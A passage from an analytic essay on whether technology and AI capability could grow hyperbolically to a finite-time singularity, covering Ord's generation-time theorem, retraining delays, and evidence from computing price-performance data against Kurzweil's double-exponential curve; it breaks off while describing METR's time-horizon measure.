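A model that predicts a physical quantity will become infinite at a finite date must fail before that date. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a strict mathematical singularity. He adds that today's computers are so far from physical limits that growth could still transform the world before reaching those limits.

Sandberg thinks such a model can still fit well for a time. He compares it to theories of gravity, which also contain mathematical singularities. Physicists take these to mark where the theory stops applying, and use it everywhere else. Sandberg would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. Kendiukhov (2020) adds in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that the date of the infinity can be used to estimate when the pattern of growth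 will change, even though an infinite level is impossible.

The usefulness of that estimate depends on how much growth occurs before the model fails. In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, a failure after the first doubling would come almost six years before the infinity. A failure after tenfold growth would come about fourteen months before it, and a failure after hundredfold growth only six weeks before.

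The best-known test of such a date comes from an equation that Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted in 1960 to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. It predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), its forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than many demographers' projections, and population began to fall behind the curve only around 1993, about halfway through the 66 years between the equation's publication and the predicted date. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

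Sandberg dates the failure of such population curves to about 1970. The population growth rate had stopped rising by around then, more than twenty years before the population itself fell below von Foerster's curve. Anyone who tracks only the size of a quantity may therefore be late to notice that its hyperbolic growth has ended.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, interpret such singularities as signs of "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime". World population is a poor example, because its growth slowed gradually as birth rates fell. The equation correctly implied that its own pattern would have to end by 2026, but not what would replace it. Vinge (1993), in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to cause a change as great as the rise of human life. He called this a singularity because "our old models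 must be discarded" there, a reason that does not depend on any particular growth curve.

Some measures can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in every thousand hours of work, and engineers remove two of them each year. The average time between errors rises from 100 hours to 125, 167, 250 and 500, then becomes infinite after five years, when no errors are left. This growth is exactly hyperbolic, but the machine has only stopped making a particular kind of mistake. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. He warns that a narrow measure of AI ability could become infinite in this way while the system still lacked other important abilities.

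### Why measurements over a limited range cannot settle it

Whether the integral converges depends on f at levels that nobody has reached yet. Any finite stretch of growth adds a finite amount of time to the total, so data collected so far can't show whether the total is finite. If f is assumed to be a power law, measuring its exponent over a short range is enough, but only because the assumption applies the same exponent to every higher level.

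In Moravec's combined model, growth can look exponential for decades even though speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years, and computers at first contribute a millionth as much to research as people do. After 20 years, speed has risen about a thousandfold, but its relative growth rate is only 0.1% higher than at the start. After 30 years it is 3.4% higher, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Speed becomes infinite shortly before year 40.

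Kendiukhov reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which people do all the engineering until AI is as capable as they are. Before that point, human ability is constant and AI capability grows exponentially, regardless of how AI would later improve itself. The early data therefore fit many different functions for the later stage. He suggests looking for the change in growth during the period when AI already helps with its own development but has not yet matched people.

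He also suggests that an upward bend on a logarithmic graph can indicate an approaching infinity. This is weak evidence, since a double exponential bends upward too. Suppose a quantity doubles in four years and then again in three. If growth is hyperbolic, the next two doublings will take 2.25 and 1.69 years, and the quantity will be infinite sixteen years after the start. If growth is double exponential, they will take 2.40 and 2.00 years, and the quantity will have doubled only seven times after sixteen years. The forecasts for the third doubling differ by about eight weeks.

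Strong acceleration can also wrongly suggest that growth will reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose f(W) is W² until knowledge has grown a thousandfold, and 1,000·W after that because some step in research cannot go any faster. Growth is exactly hyperbolic for about ten doublings. It then becomes exponential, at a very high rate, and knowledge remains finite at every date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that an estimated exponent above 1 is some evidence that growth will reach infinity at a finite date, and an exponent below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is proof. Ord recommends also studying how the exponent has been changing and how far researchers can shorten the time between rounds of improvement.

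## How the time each improvement takes limits acceleration

A faster chip must be built before it can help design its successor. Equations such as dW/dt = f(W) leave out this wait, because in them every gain in knowledge speeds up research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord argues that the wait largely determines whether growth can become infinite. He calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

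### Doublings that take two years, one year, half a year

The argument known as Solomonoff's law already proceeds in rounds, with computing speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months and so on, a series that adds up to four years. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. Ord credits the series to Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's 1985 essay contains only something like the first step. In that essay, the time computing costs take to halve falls from four years to two once artificial researchers match the human community in number.

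The same assumption can also be written as a continuous equation. Let x be the researchers' speed, with x = 1 at the start. They double computing speed in two years of their own time, and they live through x such years in each calendar year, so

dx/dt = (ln 2/2)·x²

The solution becomes infinite after 2/ln 2 years, which is about 2.9 instead of 4.

The dates differ because the continuous researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately. They are already working faster halfway to the first doubling, so that doubling takes them 1.44 years. In the series, researchers work at the old speed until the new machine is finished. They would reach infinite speed after 3.0 years if they moved to a new machine after every 10% gain, and after 5.3 years if they waited for every fourfold gain.

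Writers easily confuse the two versions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines engineers who run as software on the chips they design. He solves a continuous equation, then describes the result as a doubling after 18 months, another after nine, and so on. The doublings he describes take 36 months in total, but the solution to his equation reaches infinity after 26.

### Rounds of fixed length

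Both versions become infinite because the rounds keep getting shorter. Now suppose that every round takes a year, however capable the machines become. Let A(n) be their capability after n rounds, and let each round add the square of the current level:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + A(n)²

In the continuous counterpart, dA/dt = A², A starts at 1 and becomes infinite after exactly one year, by which time the version in rounds has only reached 2.

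| Round | Level at the end | Growth factor | Doubling time during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 7 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807 | 1.1 months |
| 6 | 10.7 trillion | 3.3 million | 17 days |

This is double exponential growth. After n rounds the level is close to 1.598 raised to the power 2^n, so the number of digits roughly doubles every year. After ten years, the level has 209 digits. It is still finite, because each of the ten rounds added a finite amount.

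Even a much steeper rule cannot change that. Ord considers a rule in which each round adds e^A to A. If A starts at 1, the first three rounds raise it to 3.7, 45 and about 3 × 10^19, and the fourth raises it to a number with some 14 billion billion digits.

The last column of the table shows why Ord warns against treating a doubling time that shrinks towards zero as a sign of infinity. Doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it improves capability, so a loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. In the table, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though every round still takes a year. This can happen whether or not capability becomes infinite in a finite time, but that infinity is impossible if the length of a round never falls below some minimum.

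This result also holds if capability grows smoothly rather than in jumps, at a rate that depends on its level a year earlier: dA/dt = f(A(t − 1)). The gain during any one year then depends only on the previous year's levels, which are finite, so the gain is finite too.

### Ord's theorem

When generation times can change, Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

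- the generation times have a finite sum;
- the gains have an infinite sum.

These conditions are enough for capability to pass every level by the end of the total time. Because the gains have no limit, a finite number of rounds takes capability past any given level, and those rounds end before the total time is up.

Both conditions are also necessary. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and their gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that sum, even after infinitely many rounds.

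Ord names the condition on time after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps. Hutter says some physical theories, taken in isolation, would allow a "Zeno machine" that completes infinitely many computations in finite time, but he thinks modern physics raises severe barriers to one.

Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough, however large the gain in each round. Suppose the first round takes a year and the nth machine works n times as fast as the first. The rounds then last 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on. The first hundred take 5.2 years and the first million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If the nth machine is instead n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds fit into 1.64 years, and capability reaches infinity in that time even if each round adds only one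 unit.

Chalmers gives an example in which both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Each machine needs two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Without the gain in speed, intelligence would rise by 10% every two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If speed rose by only 10% per generation, speed and intelligence would take 22 years to pass every finite level.

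Whether growth becomes infinite in finite time is a poor guide to how fast it is in practice. Ord compares two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second loop has a singularity, which it reaches after about a century. But if both start at 1, then after four rounds, or just over two years, the first has reached a 620-digit number and the second has reached 3.1.

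### What fixed rounds do for the double exponential

Kurzweil's second statement is much easier to satisfy when every round of improvement takes the same amount of time. In continuous models, lasting double exponential growth requires exact values of the exponents, but with fixed-length rounds, any total exponent p above 1 produces it. Once capability is high, each round raises it to roughly the power p, which multiplies its logarithm by about p.

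Sandberg's objection to Kurzweil's spending model fails if each improvement takes time, because feedback from knowledge to spending then makes the double exponential steeper but leaves it finite at every date. The time each improvement takes is a better reason to expect finite growth than Kurzweil's preference for a logarithm, but neither of his derivations includes that time.

With rounds of fixed length, however, Kurzweil's network equation no longer produces double exponential growth, though growth is still faster than exponential. If each round adds W·ln W and W starts at 2, the first five rounds multiply W by 1.7, 2.2, 3.0, 4.1 and 5.5. Ord's general conclusion still holds. With fixed rounds, growth is normally faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, while continuous models produce such growth only in a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and a singularity.

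### How short a round can get

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might improve AI range in length from seconds to decades. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. Improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that organises an AI system's work, can take the system only seconds, but Ord expects such fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

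Faster computers may do little to shorten the time each improvement in chips takes. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed ones from 2018. He had never worked at Intel, but he guessed that a doubling would take 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18. On his figures, making computers about a hundred times faster would shorten the doubling time by only 6%. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together.

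Yudkowsky's engineers, who live on their own chips, escape this limit because he also speeds up their robots, sensors and factories. After six doublings they run 64 times as fast as people, so a technical obstacle that requires ten years of work delays them by only eight weeks. But if one manufacturing step always took a month, the wait would feel like more than five years to them, and no new generation of chips could arrive in less than a month. Yudkowsky calls his scenario unrealistic and notes that if sensors and manipulators are the bottleneck, their rate of improvement determines the pace of progress.

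Training each new AI model also adds a delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the training time for a leading model at about three months and the gap between releases of such models at one to two years.

### The phases Ord expects

If generation times have a minimum, Ord finds the following sequence plausible. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, capability grows exponentially again, but at the faster rate that machines allow. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling. This ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself, because it might come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of training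 data about skills that people seldom put into words.

If no chip generation can take less than three months, the halving series shows the middle of this sequence. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. At the four-year mark, where the original series becomes infinite, speed has risen 32-fold. Speed then grows 16-fold a year and reaches about 540 million times its starting level after ten years.

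In this sequence, the growth rate rises only during the transition from one constant rate to another. Kurzweil's second statement could look true during that transition but would be false before and after it. This result depends on Ord's assumption that each round multiplies capability by the same factor, which he does not support with measurements. If each round multiplied capability by more than the last, as under the squaring rule, growth would keep accelerating after generation times stopped falling. If each round only added a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

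Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI's improvement of AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

### How far continuous models survive

Defenders of continuous models can accept the theorem and still use the equations as long as each round of improvement brings a small gain. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, but engineers can safely treat the rise as smooth if each step is small.

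Suppose each round of improvement raises the level of technology by a tenth of the square of its current value, starting from 1. If the same growth were continuous, the level would become infinite after ten rounds. After five rounds, the continuous version is at 2.0 and the round-by-round version at 1.8. After ten, the round-by-round version has reached only 6, but it passes a million during round sixteen. If technology has a ceiling at a million times the starting level, growth in rounds therefore reaches it about six rounds later than continuous growth would. That delay is a year and a half if each round is a three-month training run, but twelve years if each is a two-year chip generation.

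Defenders can also argue that training need not keep taking three months. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, the efficiency of AI software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers use to train an equally capable model in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer than it would without retraining. In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency would have been enough, two are necessary. The delay could be much larger if developers cannot spread training over enough chips.

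These figures suggest that a minimum training time might not matter for a long while. Shortening a run from 90 days to a week takes 3.7 halvings, and efficiency doubles six times with each halving. Software would by then be about 4.5 million times as efficient, and it might well have reached some other limit first. There is no comparable calculation for chips, but Ord's objection is stronger for them because they take a long time to design and manufacture.

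The delay is larger in Forethought's simple spreadsheet models, which assume that AI has just taken over all AI research and that the first training run lasted 100 days. In one case, capability becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Starting with a 30-day run reduces the 16 months to 10. However, these models can't be used to test Ord's objection. Their retraining is continuous and adds every improvement to the working AI with no minimum delay, so nothing stops capability from becoming infinite.

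Some improvements need no retraining, such as better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways to run a model. Forethought thinks these could allow very fast acceleration. If even a small part of the feedback has no minimum delay and can continue without limit, growth again leads to a singularity, however slow the other loops are. Ord expects the gains from these fast loops to run out because each affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He proposes that leading AI companies might have to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

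## Whether the record of computing hardware shows acceleration

Ord's phases and Kurzweil's double exponential both include a long period in which growth speeds up. Computing hardware is a good place to look for such a period because records of its prices and speeds go back to the nineteenth century. Kurzweil found that the doubling time across his 49 machines fell from three years to two and then to one. Others who collected such data agree that computing improved much faster at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, but they disagree about when it sped up. The date matters for forecasts because a speed-up that was over by 1950 is no reason to expect another one before 2045.

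### Three accounts of the twentieth century

In *What Next?* (1999), Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, drew a graph much like Kurzweil's. He multiplied each machine's operations per second by the number of bits in an operation and divided by the system's price. He saw three growth curves: one before transistors, one for machines with separate electronic parts, and one for machines whose chips held very large numbers of transistors.

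In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of a standard computation on each of 253 devices, including the cost of running the machine. The table gives the doubling times of computing power per dollar in all three accounts; Nordhaus's are converted from his growth rates.

| | Kurzweil | Gray | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 years (1910–1950) | 7 years (1890–1960) | over 100 years (before 1945) |
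| Middle | 2 years (1950–1966) | 2.3 years (1955–1985) | 1.9 years (1945–1985) |
| Late | 1 year (around 2000) | 1 year (from 1985) | 1 year (1985–2006) |

Kurzweil, Gray and Nordhaus nearly agree on how fast computing power per dollar grew after the Second World War, but they disagree widely about the decades before it. Between 1910 and 1950, it rose about 10,000-fold at Kurzweil's rate, 50-fold at Gray's and 12-fold at Nordhaus's, and almost all of Nordhaus's gain came after 1945.

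Nordhaus warns that his early figures may contain large errors. He found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference between a 12-fold gain and a 10,000-fold one. The choice of machines must explain much of that difference, and the choice of costs may explain some of it.

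Nordhaus also estimated a separate growth rate for each decade after 1945. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives a doubling time for any date, so it can be compared directly with those estimates.

| Period | Growth rate per year (Nordhaus) | Doubling time (Nordhaus) | Doubling time at mid-period (Kurzweil's curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
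| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The doubling time shrinks in every period on Kurzweil's curve, but Nordhaus's estimates show it lengthening for three decades, falling by more than two-thirds around 1985, and then lengthening slightly. Only the speed-ups of 1945 and 1985 are well supported statistically.

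AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by a recovery. This is weak confirmation, because their study and Nordhaus's both used John McCallum's list of computers. Nordhaus left the cause of the slowdown open. The slowdown fits poorly with Kurzweil's proposed feedback, in which growing resources speed up progress, because Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort on chips was rising from the early 1970s.

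The pattern might also come from changes in how computing power was measured. Nordhaus had to link several measures into one index, using the speed of addition for the oldest machines, composite formulas for the post-war ones, and suites of test programs for recent ones. To check the index, a colleague had an ordinary Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the computer was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, while the index gave 410 billion. The index therefore gets the total improvement about right, though it could still have placed some of it in the wrong decade.

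### Straight segments or a smooth curve

On a logarithmic graph, Gray's account is three straight lines, each steeper than the last, and Kurzweil's is a single curve that bends upward throughout. Both can fit the same data closely, because a few short straight lines can approximate any gentle curve.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. If growth follows straight segments, the latest doubling time lasts until the trend breaks, and the next break could be a slowdown. On the smooth curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If both start from the level and growth rate of Kurzweil's curve in 2000, the curve reaches 14 times the level of the straight line by 2026.

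A smooth curve can also make a single past speed-up look like continuing acceleration. Suppose a technology doubled every seven years until 1945 and every 18 months from then on. A double exponential fitted to its levels in 1900, 1950 and 2000 gives a doubling time of ten months in 2000 and six months in 2020, although the true doubling time has been 18 months since 1945. The curve would be about thirty times too low in 1975, so good data from the middle of the period would reveal the error, though data from only two or three badly chosen machines might not.

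Straight segments have their own weakness because someone has to decide where they begin and end. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi divided the history of Intel's processors into three segments, each flatter than the one before. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Tuomi concluded in 2002 that Moore's law had never been valid.

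Tuomi's own end points support a milder conclusion. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is a doubling every two years on average, as Moore forecast in 1975. Tuomi's last segment ends just before the count jumped because Intel began to put more fast memory on the processor chip. One version of its Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and the next, a couple of months later, had 19 million, with all the extra transistors used for memory.

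Tuomi argues more convincingly that "computing power" has no single definition. Intel's 8088 needed about 12 clock cycles for an average instruction, while a processor of 2002 could complete three or more instructions in one cycle. Test programs were meant to solve this problem, but their designers deliberately made new versions incompatible with old ones, and manufacturers learned to write compilers that did well on the tests. Without an agreed quantity to measure, nobody can show that computing power is growing exponentially or that its growth is slowing.

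Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used himself "never really existed" (quoted in Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*). The first, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The second, then a recent purchase, ran a billion instructions per second and cost $2,000.

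Muehlhauser and Rieber think Tuomi and Kurzweil talked past each other because Tuomi used "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it loosely. Tuomi did not deny that computers had improved enormously, or claim that they had improved linearly.

Kurzweil's example shows how large the improvement was. If the first machine cost three million dollars and he bought the second in 2003, price-performance rose six-million-fold, doubling every 19 months on average even before adjusting for inflation. But a comparison of two machines gives only that average, so it can't settle the dispute over whether the doubling time was shrinking, constant or lengthening in between.

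### A statistical test on six series

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is a more careful attempt by four researchers at the Santa Fe Institute. It reanalyses data that Koh and Magee published in 2006 on the storage, transmission and processing of information. There are six series, one for performance and one for performance per dollar in each of the three categories. Five of them begin in the nineteenth century. Storage, for example, runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks.

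Nagy and colleagues used only record-setting entries, those that beat everything before them, so gaps in the data do little harm as long as the best machines are included.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate and independent errors. Neither assumption held in the reanalysis. When one record lies above the trend, the next tends to lie above it too, so treating them as separate pieces of evidence makes any result look more certain than it is. The new model therefore allowed errors to be correlated, less strongly as the time between records grows.

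For the trend, they used a family of curves:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). Differentiating the general formula gives

dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ)

This is the power law with a total exponent p of 1 − λ. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time changes by λ·ln 2 years each year. For example, when λ is −0.1, p is 1.1 and the doubling time shrinks by about 25 days every year until it reaches zero.

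In all six series, λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues could reject the plain exponential. Each fitted curve also becomes infinite at a particular date, but these dates were so uncertain that the researchers considered them useless for predicting when anything would happen.

Because rejecting one curve does not show that another is correct, they also compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of exponentials that meet at a break. They chose the date of the break with a statistical procedure rather than by eye. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely after it.

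A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually get closer to the data, whether or not it is the right one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by charging for each adjustable number:

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points, and L the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. Lower scores are better. The exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the pair of exponentials has six. With 30 data points, each additional parameter adds 3.4 to the score, so the pair of exponentials must make the data about 5.5 times as probable as the hyperbola does to get the same score.

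The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in all six series except bandwidth, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to rank these three models. Only the plain exponential was clearly ruled out, and a second test rejected it in favour of the pair of exponentials in all six series.

This is good evidence that the growth rate did not stay constant over a century or more. It is much weaker evidence that the rate was still rising at the end, because a single break in the trend would also rule out a plain exponential. In the computing series, a break in the 1940s could explain the whole result.

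Nagy and colleagues distrust the pair of exponentials for forecasting, because a series that can have two trends could also have a third. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who warned that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They also admit that a model's close fit to past data does not reliably show how well it will predict the future, and that the double exponential might still predict best.

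An appendix suggests a mechanism for the hyperbola. An innovation is ready only when the last of its requirements is met. If the requirements are numerous and fairly independent, the finishing time follows one of three standard distributions, one of which has a latest possible date. The appendix then sets the cost of a technology at −ln F, where F is the probability that the innovation is ready by a given time. That cost is 0.69 when F is 50%, 0.01 when F is 99%, and zero when F reaches 100%. Performance per dollar, the inverse of cost, therefore becomes infinite on the latest possible date. The argument produces the right formula, but the infinity comes from assuming that a technology costs nothing once it is certain to be ready, which is not true of any real technology.

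A follow-up to this work, *singularity as phase transition* (2011), criticises leading writers on the Singularity for dismissing hyperbolic growth only because infinite progress is impossible. The criticism is fair, for the reasons Sandberg gave, but the six series do not support hyperbolic growth over the alternatives.

### Kurzweil's curve and the processors of 2023

Data from later machines can separate these curves much better than more data from the same century, because Kurzweil's formula, published in 2001, gives a definite number for every year since. It predicts 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, and ten times as many in 2026.

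A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), collects prices and speeds for several processors and places one of them, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, on Kurzweil's trend. The comments add figures for a second card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, at lower numerical precision, which means using fewer bits for each number. A chip can do more calculations a second with shorter numbers, and 8 bits can be enough for neural networks, though other scientific work needs 32 or more. The last column gives the year in which Kurzweil's curve reached the same level.

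| Processor and precision | Price | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the 2023 curve | Year on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | $1,600 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 208-fold | 2016 |
| RX 7600, 32-bit | $270 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135-fold | 2016 |
| H100, 8-bit, skipping zeros | $30,603 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 83-fold | 2017 |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | $1,600 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26-fold | 2019 |
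| RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | $1,600 | 8.3 × 10^14 | 13-fold | 2020 |

Every processor in the table falls below the curve. The post fitted its own line to Kurzweil's graph by eye, and a gap of two powers of ten is easy to miss on a graph that covers more than twenty. The gap looks smaller when measured in time, with the processors three to seven years behind the curve.

Correcting for inflation since 2000 would raise these figures by a factor of less than two, because Kurzweil's $1,000 is in older dollars. Counting the price of a whole computer would lower them, because his historical points are complete machines, while these prices buy only a card or chip. Nordhaus gives an example from 2005 in which the processor cost $218 and the computer around it cost $809.

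Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward assume neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper, so he could object that 32-bit arithmetic is the wrong test. He was right that these calculations would become cheaper. Chip makers now build special circuits for them, which account for the high 8-bit figures in the table. But on the RTX 4090 these circuits multiply speed by only 8, or by 16 when the chip can skip zeros.

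High profits explain part of the shortfall. In the comments, one reader argues that scarcity inflated Nvidia's prices about tenfold. The markup appears smaller from another reader's figures. Nvidia took in $61 billion in the financial year ending January 2024 and spent $17 billion producing what it sold. If it had charged only that cost, its customers would have got 3.6 times as much computing for their money. The H100 would still be about 23 times below the curve, even using its speed when it skips zeros. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, earned hardly any operating profit in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices.

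Price-performance would have had to rise 130-fold in three years to return to the curve by 2026, even starting from the most favourable figure in the table.

### Whether the recent doubling time is shrinking

A temporary slowdown could explain a single year's shortfall, so the trend since the 1990s matters more. A former chip designer who commented on the post used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest systems to work out how long each hundredfold gain in floating-point calculations per dollar had taken. Floating-point calculations are the kind used in science and in neural networks. According to the curve, each gain should have taken less time than the one before.

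| Hundredfold gain | Actual time | Implied doubling time | Time on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1997 | 6 years | 11 months | 7.9 years |
| From 2003 | 9 years | 16 months | 7.4 years |
| From 2012 | 11 years | 20 months | 6.6 years |

For the first six years, progress was faster than Kurzweil's formula predicts. It then slowed, while the formula predicted that it would speed up. The list mixes different kinds of machine, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the doubling time nearly doubled, which is unlikely to be just noise. The average over all 26 years is a doubling every 16 months, the same figure Kurzweil gives in his 2024 book, but this average hides the slowdown.

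The post mentions recent analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. It argues that they cover only the era of the graphics processor, which is one S-curve among many, and that a new kind of hardware could restore the older trend. It adds that anyone in the past century who extended an exponential a decade ahead would have guessed too low.

Nordhaus's estimates don't support this. Forecasters who assumed that each period's growth rate would continue for the next ten years would have guessed too high for the decades starting in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995, by factors between 1.3 and 4.4, and too low for those starting in 1945 and 1985, by factors of about 90 and 190. This record is a reason to allow for another sudden jump, but it isn't evidence of the smoothly shrinking doubling time that Kurzweil's second statement requires.

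### How the answer depends on the measure

The slowdown since 2000 appears in some measures earlier than in others. Muehlhauser and Rieber compared several up to 2014:

- Clock speed, the number of ticks per second of a processor's clock, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. *The Singularity Is Near* had printed an industry projection for 2001 to 2016 that turned out far too high.
- The capacity of a memory chip of the DRAM type, the main working memory of computers, doubled every 18 months for about twenty years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once.
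- The price of hard-disk storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years. In October 2011 floods in Thailand destroyed several factories, prices rose for a while, and they then stayed comparatively flat.
- Instructions per second per dollar kept growing exponentially, with no sign of a slowdown or of acceleration.

The last measure is the closest to Kurzweil's own and the most favourable to his first statement, but it does not support his second. The number of transistors on a chip also kept growing after 2004, as manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. A program that can't divide its work among those processors gains little, so its users would have noticed the slowdown long before it appeared in the price-performance figures.

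Even two tests of the same machines can give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared 30 personal computers from late 1998 and 1999 on two suites of everyday office tasks. Performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one and 24% a year on the other, or doubling times of 1.8 and 2.9 years. Inquiries to the suites' publishers produced no explanation. The gap between the two results is larger than most of the decade-to-decade changes that Kurzweil's curve implies.

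Gray attributed the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware that improved by 60% a year and software that improved by 40%. Hardware performance alone would have doubled about every 18 months, so comparing Gray's one-year figure with an earlier period of pure hardware progress overstates the acceleration in hardware.

Falling precision can create acceleration in the same way. If 32-bit performance per dollar doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade. If a graph starts the decade with 32-bit calculations and ends it with 8-bit ones on a chip like the RTX 4090, the switch adds three more doublings, and the doubling time appears to be 15 months. The gain is real for someone who runs neural networks, but it cannot be repeated many times, because a number needs at least one bit. Gray's measure largely avoids the problem, since it multiplies operations by their length in bits. By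 that measure, the 8-bit circuits of the RTX 4090 are only twice as powerful as its 32-bit ones.

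## Whether measures of AI ability show acceleration

Unlike computing power, AI ability can't be counted in units, and most tests of it report the share of questions a system gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. The time horizon has no such ceiling, because it rates tasks by how long skilled people need for them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most arguments about the pace of AI progress now involve METR's graph of time horizons, and Tadepalli used the same trend to estimate the returns to automating new research tasks. The graph clearly shows at least roughly exponential growth, but it is much harder to tell whether the relative growth rate is also rising.

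### From timed people to a trend line

METR first times people on self-contained tasks that a program can score. These people are paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people between a second and about 30 hours.

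Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

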